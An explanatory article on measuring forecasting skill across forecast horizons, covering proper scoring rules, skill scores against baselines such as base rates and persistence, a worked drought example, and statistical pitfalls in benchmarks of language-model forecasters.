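# Measuring how AI forecasting skill changes with horizon, against simple baselines

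## Scores, simple baselines and forecast horizons

A forecast predicts something that people can check later, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, how much a shop will sell next quarter or who will win an election. AI systems now make all these kinds of forecast. Weather models trained on decades of past weather compute the state of the atmosphere days ahead. Time-series models predict the next values in a series of numbers, such as sales or electricity demand. Large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) assign probabilities to answers to written questions about politics, business or sport.

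Researchers grade forecasts with a score, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The number means little on its own. A weather forecaster who is right nine days in ten may be very good, or may work in a desert, where predicting "no rain" every day would have done as well. So researchers also score a baseline, a simple rule applied to the same cases, and measure how much the forecaster improves on it. That improvement usually depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is made. Most things are easier to predict an hour ahead than a year ahead, often for the simple rule too, and the forecaster's lead over the rule can shrink or grow as the horizon lengthens.

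### Forecast horizon and knowledge gap

The forecast horizon, which weather forecasters call lead time, is the time between making a forecast and the date its outcome is determined. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, defines the task formally. At time t the forecaster has an information set I_t, which is everything available strictly before t. For a question about an event, the forecaster states P(Z = 1 | I_t), where Z equals 1 if the event happens. The outcome arrives at a later date τ, so the horizon is τ − t. For a series of numbers, the forecaster gives a distribution over the next H values, and the horizons run from one step to H steps.

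*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) describes two ways to collect forecasts at many horizons. An evaluator can fix the starting date and forecast one, two, three steps ahead, or fix the horizon and vary the starting date. With a single starting date, each horizon falls on only one calendar date, so the effect of the horizon can't be separated from the effect of events around that date. For example, monthly travel forecasts that all start in January 2020 would show a jump in error at a horizon of two or three months because of the pandemic.

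Evaluating language models also requires measuring the knowledge gap, which is the time between the end of a model's training data and the outcome. If a model whose training data end in January 2026 is asked on 1 November 2026 about a vote on 8 November, the horizon is one week and the knowledge gap is more than nine months. If the model is asked on 1 February instead, the horizon is forty weeks and the knowledge gap is the same.

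A search tool can supply news from the months between the model's training cutoff and the date of asking. Without one, the date of asking hardly matters, because the model has only its training knowledge and any hints in the question's wording. A "one week ahead" score for such a model is closer to a nine-month score. Search may not fully make up for the missing knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which models' accuracy on questions drawn from news articles fell over time even when they could retrieve documents.

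The knowledge gap can also be negative, in which case the outcome lies inside the training data and a good score may reflect memory. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage and distinguish it from feature leakage, where the inputs contain information from after the forecast date.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models and two Qwen models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It labelled questions "post-cutoff" if the outcome came on or after 30 June 2025. But according to the paper's own list of models, three of the four Claude models had training data that ran later than that, one of them to January 2026, so some "post-cutoff" outcomes may have been in their training data. The paper reports few affected questions for the two Opus models it compares. It also pools all questions after the boundary, so it doesn't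 show how accuracy changes as the time between a model's training cutoff and the outcome grows.

### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to stop weather forecasters from gaming their grades. Under many scoring systems of the time a forecaster could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by stating an honest opinion, and Brier noted that it is often easier to analyse the scoring formula than the weather. The remedy was to take forecasts as probabilities and average their squared errors. For yes-or-no events, with forecast pᵢ and outcome xᵢ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the modern version is

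Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula sums the squared errors over every category, counting both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score for a yes-or-no event. Scores in older papers that use the original formula need to be halved before they can be compared with modern ones.

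The score removes the incentive to hedge because it is proper: its expected value is best when forecasters state the probability they actually believe. The proof takes two lines. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and since only (p − q)² depends on p, the minimum is at p = q. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%. The leftover term q(1 − q) is the part nobody can avoid. If an event is a true coin flip as seen from today, the best forecaster in the world expects 0.25 on it.

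Plausible alternatives fail this test. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) examines the absolute error, |p − x|. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%, so this score rewards exaggeration.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general definition of a proper scoring rule in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. S(P, Q) is the expected reward for announcing distribution P when the truth follows Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Simple accuracy, the share of questions where the likelier answer came true, is proper but not strictly so. It gives forecasts of 55% and 95% the same score, so it is a poor measure for anyone who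 cares about probabilities.

### The logarithmic score and confident errors

The other common proper score for events is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. Lower is again better, and with natural logarithms a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.69.

When a forecast is already badly wrong, greater confidence barely raises the Brier score but keeps raising the logarithmic score. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the Brier score is 0.81 and the logarithmic score is 2.3. At 1%, the scores are 0.98 and 4.6, and at 0.1% they are 0.998 and 6.9. A forecast of zero gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

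The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for rare events. If the true probability is 2% and the forecast is 0.1%, a twentyfold understatement, the expected Brier score worsens by about 2%, too little to notice in any realistic sample, while the expected logarithmic score worsens by about 42%. The logarithmic score is therefore better for evaluating forecasts of unlikely disasters. However, a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes the average penalty infinite, even over a thousand questions, so anyone who uses the logarithmic score has to decide beforehand how to treat forecasts of exactly 0 or 100%.

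### Scores for categories and quantities

Many outcomes have more than two ordered categories, so some wrong forecasts are closer than others. Suppose a season's rainfall can be below, near or above normal, and it turns out to be above. One forecaster gave 60% to "near" and 40% to "above"; another gave 60% to "below" and 40% to "above". Brier's original formula gives both a score of 0.72. The ranked probability score, which meteorologists developed for ordered categories, uses cumulative probabilities. At each boundary between categories, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will fall below the boundary, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The sum of these squares is 0.36 for the first forecaster and 0.72 for the second.

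The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to quantities such as temperature. It is the integral of the Brier score over every possible threshold, a definition that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Matheson and Winkler in 1976:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast probability of a value at or below y, x is the observed value, and the bracketed term is 1 where y is at least x and 0 elsewhere. The CRPS also equals E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|, which is easier to compute, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. If a forecast gives even odds to 10° and 14° and the temperature turns out to be 12°, the average miss is 2° and half the average difference between draws is 1°, so the score is 1°. A single-number forecast of 14° would have scored 2°, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error. Evaluators can therefore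 compare single-number and probabilistic forecasts on one scale, in the units of the quantity being forecast.

Those units become a nuisance when a test covers many series at once. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, describe a re-examination of a well-known competition in which 5 of the 1,001 series dominated the rankings by root mean squared error. Percentage errors remove the units but blow up whenever the actual value is zero or close to it. Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the way out:

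MASE = (mean absolute error of the forecasts) ÷ (mean absolute change from one step to the next in the training data)

The denominator is the average error of one-step-ahead persistence forecasts within the training data. A persistence forecast assumes that the latest value will continue. The documentation for the software package mlr3forecast gives a seasonal version, which compares each training value with the one a season earlier. According to the documentation, a score below one means the forecast beat the naive baseline.

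That reading is safe only for forecasts one step ahead. The denominator uses one-step errors whatever the horizon of the forecasts in the numerator. Hyndman and Koehler state that a value of 2 means errors twice the size of the one-step errors in the training data. If a series wanders at random, the typical persistence error grows with the square root of the horizon, so persistence has a MASE of about 3 nine steps ahead. A method with a MASE of 2.4 at that horizon is about 20% better than persistence, even though its score is well above 1. To learn whether a method beats persistence nine steps ahead, an evaluator has to score persistence at that horizon too.

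### Skill scores

The skill score does exactly that kind of comparison, for any score where perfection is 0:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who does no better than the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. If an event happens 10% of the time, someone who always forecasts 10% gets a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, with no insight into any single case. Measured against that baseline, a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.08 has a skill of only 11%. On events that happen half the time, the constant forecast scores 0.25, so a Brier score of 0.20 amounts to 20% skill, even though it is a worse Brier score than 0.08.

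Li and colleagues' results shrink in the same way. Their Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later questions, better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. But a constant forecast at the frequency of "yes" scored 0.216, so the models' skill against that baseline was only between 11% and 15%. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.234, which was worse than the constant forecast and gave it a skill of about −8%.

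Any weakness in a baseline carries over to the skill score. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove, for a wide class of scores, that no proper score can give all uninformed constant forecasts the same expected value, so skill has no natural zero point. When events happen 10% of the time, for example, a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 has 40% skill against a constant forecast of 50% and −67% skill against a constant forecast of 10%. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring forecasters to beat the best uninformed forecast, which is a sensible guard against flattering comparisons with weak baselines.

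Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same cases, since some places, seasons and topics are more predictable than others. They also caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the baseline's score depends on how the test cases turned out, dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others, and a forecaster can gain a little by reporting forecasts that differ from what they believe. For the Brier skill score, this advantage fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. In a test with thirty questions, it is safer to rank forecasters by their raw scores on shared questions and use the skill score only to describe the size of the difference.

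### Reliability, discrimination and uncertainty

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three parts. Put all forecasts of the same probability pₖ into a group, let nₖ be the size of the group and oₖ the share of its events that happened, and let o be the share over all N events. Then

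Brier score = reliability − discrimination + uncertainty

- reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)², the distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies (so a small value is good);
- discrimination = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)², how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently;
- uncertainty = o(1 − o), which depends on the events alone.

Murphy called discrimination "resolution", which can be confusing because forecasters also use "question resolution" to mean the moment when a question's outcome becomes known and is recorded.

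For example, a forecaster gives probabilities for 100 events, of which 30 happen. The forecaster says 10% on 60 of them, and 6 of those happen, which matches the forecast. On the other 40 the forecaster says 80%, but 24 happen, which is 60%. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Discrimination is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Reliability is 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. The Brier score is 0.016 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.166, and the skill against a constant forecast of 30% is 21%. If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, with no better idea of which events would happen, the score would have been 0.150 and the skill 29%.

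Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that the reliability and discrimination terms are both average differences between Brier scores. In the example, replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when that forecast was given improves the score by 0.016, which is the reliability term. These adjusted forecasts score 0.06 better than a constant forecast of 30%, which is the discrimination term.

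This kind of overconfidence appears in the 1950 paper that introduced the Brier score, which includes a series of 85 rain forecasts in which rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Overconfidence is easier to correct than a loss of discrimination, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. If an AI forecaster's skill falls with the horizon because its probabilities are too extreme, someone with enough past forecasts can correct them with a fixed rule. Adjusting the probabilities can't restore lost discrimination, and once it is gone the best remaining forecast is the base rate.

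### The baselines and the information they require

Seven baselines cover nearly all comparisons in practice. The table's formulas for error growth come from *The forecasters' toolbox*, a set of university course slides. They assume that a method's one-step errors are uncorrelated and have variance σ². In the formulas, h is the horizon in steps, T is the number of values in the past series, and m is the number of steps in a season.

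| Baseline | Forecast | Information required | As the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 50% on every question | None | Brier score stays at 0.25 |
| Base rate | The event's past frequency, every time | A record of comparable past cases | Flat, unless the frequency drifts |
| Persistence | The latest value or state continues | One current observation | Error variance hσ² |
| Seasonal naive | The value one season earlier repeats | The last full season and its length | Error variance (k + 1)σ², with k the whole part of (h − 1)/m |
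| Trend extrapolation | The latest value plus h times the average past change | The first and last values and the number of steps between them | Error variance h(T + h)σ²/T |
| Fitted statistical model | Output of an equation fitted to the past series | A long enough series and a fitting method | Depends on the model |
| Market price | A contract's current price, read as a probability | An open market on the same question at the same moment | Depends on what traders know |

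The value of σ² differs between methods, so the table compares how errors grow, not how large they are. A seasonal naive forecast of monthly sales has the same error variance from one to twelve months ahead, and double that at thirteen. Trend extrapolation, which draws a straight line through the first and last observations, has an error variance close to that of persistence at short horizons. With twenty years of annual data and a twenty-year horizon, its error variance is 40σ², against 20σ² for persistence. The gap widens because any error in the slope is multiplied by the horizon, so long-range trend forecasts need a long history of data.

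A base-rate forecast, which weather forecasters call climatology, has no such growth. A forecaster who relies on the usual frequency of rain on 4 July gives the same forecast in June as a decade earlier. Persistence is strong at short range and weak at long range, so the choice between these two baselines can by itself change the shape of the skill curve, which plots skill score against forecast horizon.

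For questions of the form "will this happen by a given date?", the base rate usually rises with the horizon because the event has more time to occur. If a minister has a steady 2% chance of resigning in any month, the base rate is 2% for a one-month question and about 22% for a one-year question. An evaluator who uses a single frequency as the baseline for both will credit forecasters with skill they don't have.

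Measured skill also depends on when the evaluator learns the base rate. In an example from Brier's paper, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30%, which scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. Nobody could have known that figure beforehand. A forecaster relying on a long-run frequency of, say, 20% would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so their skill was 55% against the frequency computed afterwards and 57% against the long-run frequency available in advance.

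The difference is small there but can be large elsewhere. Suppose an event happened in 10% of past cases and then in 30% of the test cases. On the modern scale, always forecasting 10% (the advance base rate) scores 0.25, and always forecasting 30% (the hindsight base rate) scores 0.21. A forecaster who scores 0.21 has 16% skill against the advance base rate and none against the hindsight base rate. The hindsight base rate is the stricter test because it is the best constant forecast for the test set, and comparing against it isolates the ability to tell one case from another. Comparing against the advance base rate measures improvement on what a sensible person could have done at the time, including any improvement from noticing that the world had changed. Frequencies have more room to drift over long horizons, so the choice of base rate matters more there. Li and colleagues used the hindsight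 base rate, computed separately for the earlier and later questions, so their 11% to 15% is skill against a rule that no one could have applied in advance.

The hindsight version is even stricter on small tests. With n independent questions, its expected score is 1 − 1/n times that of the true frequency, which makes it 10% lower with ten questions but only negligibly lower with 1,500.

Fitted statistical models are a harder test for the AI forecaster than the simple rules. The usual choice is ARIMA, a family of equations that predict each value from earlier values and earlier errors. Xu and colleagues describe ARIMA and the related state-space models as strong baselines that need little computation but cannot use news or policy announcements unless somebody first converts them into numbers. The evaluator must fit these models only on data from before the forecast date, or the baseline gains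 the same unfair advantage as an AI model with access to later information.

Unlike the other baselines, the market price reflects the judgement of everyone trading. Yang and colleagues build this baseline by normalising contract prices, so that a "yes" contract at 0.80 and a "no" contract at 0.20 become a forecast of 80%. The price has to come from the same moment as the AI forecast, because a price from an hour later may already reflect the answer. In their benchmark the models also see the current prices before they answer, so a model could match the baseline by copying it, and only a better score than the market's is evidence that the model added anything.

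## How to measure skill at each horizon

To draw a skill curve, an evaluator first chooses the horizons, for example one, three, six and twelve months. The evaluator must do this before seeing any scores, because someone who has seen them could choose the horizons that make the forecaster look best.

On each forecast date, the AI forecaster and every baseline use the same information, all of it public by that date. On 1 November, the latest published US unemployment rate is normally September's, so a persistence forecast made that day shouldn't use October's figure. Later revisions cause the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a baseline computed from those databases today would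 use numbers that didn't exist at the time.

The next step is to score in pairs. For each question i at a given horizon, the evaluator records the difference between two squared errors,

dᵢ = (bᵢ − xᵢ)² − (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where bᵢ is the baseline's probability, pᵢ the forecaster's and xᵢ the outcome. A positive dᵢ means that the forecaster did better. The skill at that horizon is the average of dᵢ divided by the baseline's Brier score, which is the same as 1 minus the ratio of the two Brier scores. The averaging has to come before the division, because a persistence forecast that turns out right has an error of 0 and nobody can divide by that.

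Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why pairs are worth the trouble. When forecasters A and B answer the same n questions, the variance of their average difference is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] ÷ n

where the variances and the covariance refer to scores on single questions. An election upset hurts nearly everyone's score, so scores on the same questions tend to move together, and the covariance term removes that shared part. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of questions.

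In Li and colleagues' test on Polymarket questions, Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1, even though their 95% intervals overlap (0.181 to 0.203 and 0.173 to 0.193). The paired difference was 0.009, with an interval that excludes zero. Li and colleagues compared models with the base rate more crudely, by checking whether the baseline's score fell outside the model's own interval. This treats the baseline's score as fixed, although it depends on the same outcomes as the model's.

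The last step is to compute a confidence interval for each skill score. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for plain averages of many questions, but it is the simplest method for a skill score, which is a ratio of averages. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement to form a sample as large as the original, recomputes the skill at every horizon, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If a question has forecasts at several horizons, the evaluator should draw them together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats several rewordings of one question the same way. To test whether skill falls between one month and six, the evaluator computes the difference between the two skill scores in each resample and checks whether the interval for that difference excludes zero.

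### A worked example with two baselines

A hypothetical region is in drought 20% of the time. Its state next month depends only on its state this month, so the monthly states form a two-state Markov chain. The correlation between its states h months apart is r = 0.9^h.

If the region is in drought now, the probability of drought h months later is 0.2 + 0.8r. If it isn't, the probability is 0.2 − 0.2r. These probabilities are 92% and 2% one month ahead, and 43% and 14% twelve months ahead. Both approach 20% as the current state becomes less relevant.

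The base-rate forecast is always 20%, which scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 at every horizon.

A persistence forecast gives 100% if there is a drought now and 0% if there isn't, so its squared error is 1 if the state has changed and 0 otherwise. The chance of going from drought to no drought is 0.2 × 0.8(1 − r), and the chance of the reverse is 0.8 × 0.2(1 − r). The Brier score for persistence is the sum of these, 0.32(1 − r).

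The best forecast given the current state is the true probability q, which has an expected score of q(1 − q). Averaged over time, this equals 0.16 minus the variance of q. Since q is 0.8r above its average a fifth of the time and 0.2r below it otherwise, the variance is 0.2 × 0.64r² + 0.8 × 0.04r² = 0.16r². This forecast therefore scores 0.16(1 − r²) on average, or 0.16(1 − 0.9^(2h)).

| Months ahead | Base rate | Persistence | Ideal forecaster | Skill against base rate | Skill against persistence | Skill against the better of the two |
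|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 81% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.075 | 53% | 14% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 28% | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 0.123 | 23% | 26% | 23% |
| 12 | 0.160 | 0.230 | 0.147 | 8% | 36% | 8% |

Persistence beats the base rate as long as r is above one half, which is true only through month 6. For the same forecasts, skill measured against the base rate alone falls from 81% to 8% over the year, while skill measured against persistence alone rises from 5% to 36%.

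Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, describes general agreement among meteorologists that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method available. Following that standard removes the highest skill scores at both ends of the table. Skill against the better of the two baselines then peaks at about 25%, at the horizon where the two are equally accurate. Someone who saw only that curve might wrongly conclude that the forecaster is especially good at predictions half a year ahead.

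The hump disappears once the evaluator mixes the two rules. The ideal forecast can be written as

r × (current state) + (1 − r) × 0.2

with the current state counted as 1 or 0. It is a weighted average of persistence and the base rate, with 90% of the weight on persistence at one month and 28% at twelve. Murphy points out that meteorologists had known for some thirty years that a linear mix of the two beats either alone, and that this had made little difference to how they graded forecasts. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if evaluators adopted the mix.

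In the drought example, the ideal forecaster's skill against the mix is zero at every horizon, as it should be, because its forecasts need only two constants and one observation. An AI forecaster that also had other information, such as soil moisture or ocean temperatures, could do better. If it scored 0.100 at six months, its skill would be 38% against the base rate, 33% against persistence and 13% against the mix, but only the 13% would reflect the extra knowledge.

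The same algebra applies to numerical series. If a series has a stable mean, a variance of σ² and a correlation of r with itself h steps later, the mean squared errors are σ² for the long-run average, 2σ²(1 − r) for persistence and σ²(1 − r²) for the best linear mix of the two. An evaluator can estimate r at each horizon from data before the forecast date to determine whether the long-run average or persistence is the stronger baseline.

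For plain yes-or-no forecasts, persistence can be much worse than the best naive forecast, even one day ahead. In *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, Briggs and Ruppert examined 321 days of rain forecasts for Oklahoma City. It rained on 27% of the days after a wet day and 19% of the days after a dry one. Since rain was unlikely in both cases, the best naive forecast was "dry" every day, which was right 79% of the time. By those frequencies, persistence would have been right about 70% of the time. A forecaster who was right 75% of the time would have beaten persistence but done worse than always forecasting "dry". In a set of 63 forecasts for New York, they also found that Accuweather's predictions 14 days ahead were worse than the best naive forecast for every kind of user.

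Many written questions, such as "Who will win the next election?", have no current state for a persistence baseline to carry forward. For these, the baseline can be a base rate from comparable past cases or, where a market exists, the market price. The evaluator should again use whichever is stronger at each horizon, judged on earlier data.

### The same questions at several distances

The drought example uses the same event at every horizon. But in most real collections of forecasts, one-week and five-year questions cover different topics, so comparing skill across horizons partly means comparing it across topics.

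The clearest evidence comes from PredictionBook and Metaculus, two websites where hobbyists record forecasts. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* uses about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus to compare Brier scores with time to the outcome in three ways: across all forecasts, between whole questions (using the time from opening to outcome), and between earlier and later forecasts on the same question. niplav later repeated the analysis on Metaculus's full records, which had 228,872 forecasts on 916 questions. A positive number in the table means accuracy was worse further from the outcome.

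| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus, public data | Metaculus, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts (correlation) | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Between questions (correlation) | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Within the same question (change in Brier score per day) | +0.0025 | +0.0030 | +0.0027 |

The values in the first two rows are close to zero and differ in sign. On PredictionBook, forecasts on longer-range questions scored slightly better, and neither of the between-question correlations on Metaculus was distinguishable from zero. The third row has the expected sign in all three datasets, meaning that forecasts on the same question get better as the outcome approaches. This contrast is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. niplav suggests that people who write long-range questions favour topics such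 as population or climate, which are easier to model than elections and markets.

The sign of the slope in the third row is more trustworthy than its size. A rise of 0.0027 per day would add almost 1 to the Brier score in a year, which is impossible for forecasts that start with a roughly normal score. niplav calls the result nonsensical. The PredictionBook figure also leaves out questions with fewer than ten forecasts, because including them gave an absurd slope of 1.37 per day.

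Charles Dillon, in an analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found the same oddity in a slightly larger PredictionBook sample. The Brier score was 0.162 for the 36,248 forecasts made less than a year ahead, 0.162 at one to three years, 0.149 at three to five years, and 0.140 for the 1,369 forecasts beyond five years. Dillon thinks a change in the questions is a very plausible explanation. A small change would be enough. If the answer was "yes" for 40% of the short-range questions and 30% of the long-range ones, the score from always forecasting the base rate would fall from 0.24 to 0.21, and the score of a forecaster with a constant skill of 32.5% would fall from 0.162 to 0.142.

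Dillon found that events happened less often than people expected, and that this bias was larger at longer horizons. Dillon fitted a straight-line correction on half the data, which turned a forecast of 50% into about 45% when the outcome was less than a year away and about 32% when it was more than five years away. Dillon acknowledges that the long-range corrections rest on few forecasts and didn't work very well on the other half of the data. Still, a single correction fitted to all horizons would mostly reflect the short ones and leave much of the long-range bias uncorrected.

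To keep topics from changing with the horizon, an evaluator can ask the same questions several times, for instance twelve, six, three and one month before a fixed outcome date, and keep only those with a forecast at every horizon. If the language model's version stays fixed, this also holds constant the knowledge gap, which is the time between the training cutoff and the outcome date. If the evaluator instead asks every question on one day and lets the outcome dates vary, the knowledge gap grows with the horizon, and the evaluator can't tell which of them hurt the score.

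One drawback of this design is that questions with a full set of forecasts tend to be about scheduled events, such as elections, because a year ahead nobody may have thought to ask about the things that turn out to matter. Some questions also resolve early and drop out, which introduces another bias. The evaluator also has to recompute the baselines at each horizon, because the time left for the event shrinks.

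If you fit a curve to such data to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than a coin flip, the answer depends mainly on the choice of curve. When niplav did this with the public Metaculus data, a logistic curve gave 3.6 years and an exponential curve gave 75 days. With the full data, the logistic curve gave 638 days and the exponential curve gave 111 days. The logistic curve fitted better both times, but only by a tiny margin.

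### What pooled scores hide

Many benchmarks publish one number for all horizons. Suppose one forecaster has 60% skill at one month and none at a year, and another has 30% at both. If the baseline scores the same at both horizons and each horizon has the same number of questions, both forecasters have a pooled skill of 30%, even though only the second would help a user planning for next year.

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) pools questions across horizons and weights them. It uses five real events, such as the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States, with names replaced and dates shifted so that models can't recall what happened. Models then give probabilities for later developments. Each question's weight is 1/(1 + 0.04t), where t is the number of days from the forecast date to the outcome, multiplied by a second factor that is larger for longer question windows.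 Under the first factor alone, an outcome 25 days away counts half as much as an immediate one, and an outcome 90 days away counts about a fifth as much.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for weighting near questions more heavily. They say that questions about the far future are noisier and that near questions are where "forecasting is hardest", which are hard to reconcile. They also show that the weighting barely affects the final scores. Without it, the score of GPT-5.5, the best of the six models, falls from 75.3 to 75.0 out of 100, and that of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro rises from 64.3 to 64.8.

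That robustness is reassuring for the ranking, but the small changes in score contain information about horizons. As the weighting goes from none to four times the standard steepness, Doubao's score falls steadily from 64.8 to 63.1, so Doubao must have done worse on near questions than on distant ones. GPT-5.5's score stays within 0.3 points. On a separate task, predicting the dates of events, GPT-5.5's score rises from 74.6 to 78.0 when Wang and colleagues leave out events in the first 30 days. Near events are usually expected to be easier, and it is impossible to tell from the pooled figures whether these reversals come from the models or from differences between near and distant questions.

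SocietyBench includes simple baselines. One forecasts the past frequency of similar events, and another, similar to persistence, uses their frequency over the last seven days. They scored 53.8 and 54.2, compared with 50 for always answering 50%. The main score uses absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts, and GPT-5.5's error was 46% smaller than the seven-day baseline's. But the baselines' scores are also pooled across horizons, so they can't be used to plot skill at each horizon.

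Pooling also causes a problem when events are more frequent at some horizons than at others. In a test with equal numbers of one-month and one-year questions, where 10% of the one-month events and 50% of the one-year events happen, a constant forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.21. Forecasting 10% on every one-month question and 50% on every one-year question gets 0.17. That counts as 19% skill, even though the forecaster hasn't distinguished between any questions at the same horizon. Hamill and Juras (2006) warned weather forecasters about a similar error, in which the Brier skill score misstates skill because places or seasons with different base rates share one baseline.

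A related weakness of the raw Brier score is that it can reward skill on near coin flips more than skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every coin flip scores 0.125. One who gives 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. If the one-year questions in a test are close to coin flips and the one-month questions are mostly about rare events, the pooled score mostly reflects skill on the one-year questions.

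### How many questions each horizon needs

Splitting a test by horizon leaves fewer questions for each point on the curve. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ between forecaster and baseline, with the usual 5% significance test, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences dᵢ. If s is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01 on the Brier scale, n is about 780 independent questions per horizon. The 0.1 is an assumption, which an evaluator should replace with a figure from a pilot test. At 0.2 the requirement quadruples to more than 3,100. Asking the same questions at every distance helps here too, since 780 questions can serve four horizons where separate sets would take 3,120.

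Long horizons usually need more questions because the forecaster's lead over the baseline shrinks. In the drought example, the ideal forecaster leads the base rate by 0.130 at one month, and about 33 independent cases are enough to detect that lead. At twelve months the lead is 0.013, the standard deviation is 0.108, and about 560 cases are needed. A test with 100 cases per horizon would probably find significant skill at one month but not at twelve, even though skill at twelve months is still 8%.

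Small tests can miss even large differences. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models predicted the outcomes of 30 venture projects. The rank correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.25 higher for one expert than for participants recruited online, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18, paired bootstrap).

All these numbers assume independent questions. When questions come in groups of m and their scores have a correlation of ρ within a group, N questions are worth only

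N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, has an extreme case. It derives about 45 questions from each maintenance rule, with a correlation of about 0.9, so its effective sample is only about 130. The margin of error for a typical score grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage was three times the naive one.

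Forecasting questions can be linked less visibly, when their answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that forecasts 2025 policy from September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in between. A model that bases its forecasts on one candidate winning will look very skilled if that candidate wins, and if many models are tested, some will have picked the right one. If 1,000 questions fall into groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they give about as much information as 150 independent questions.

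Questions tend to be more correlated at longer horizons, because one large event has more time to affect many of them. Dillon gives the example of forecasts made in 2015, many of which the pandemic would have affected whatever their topic. If every pair of questions in a test has a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size can't exceed 20, however many questions the evaluator adds from the same date. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, and they stress that both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to change, so that any one election affects only one period.

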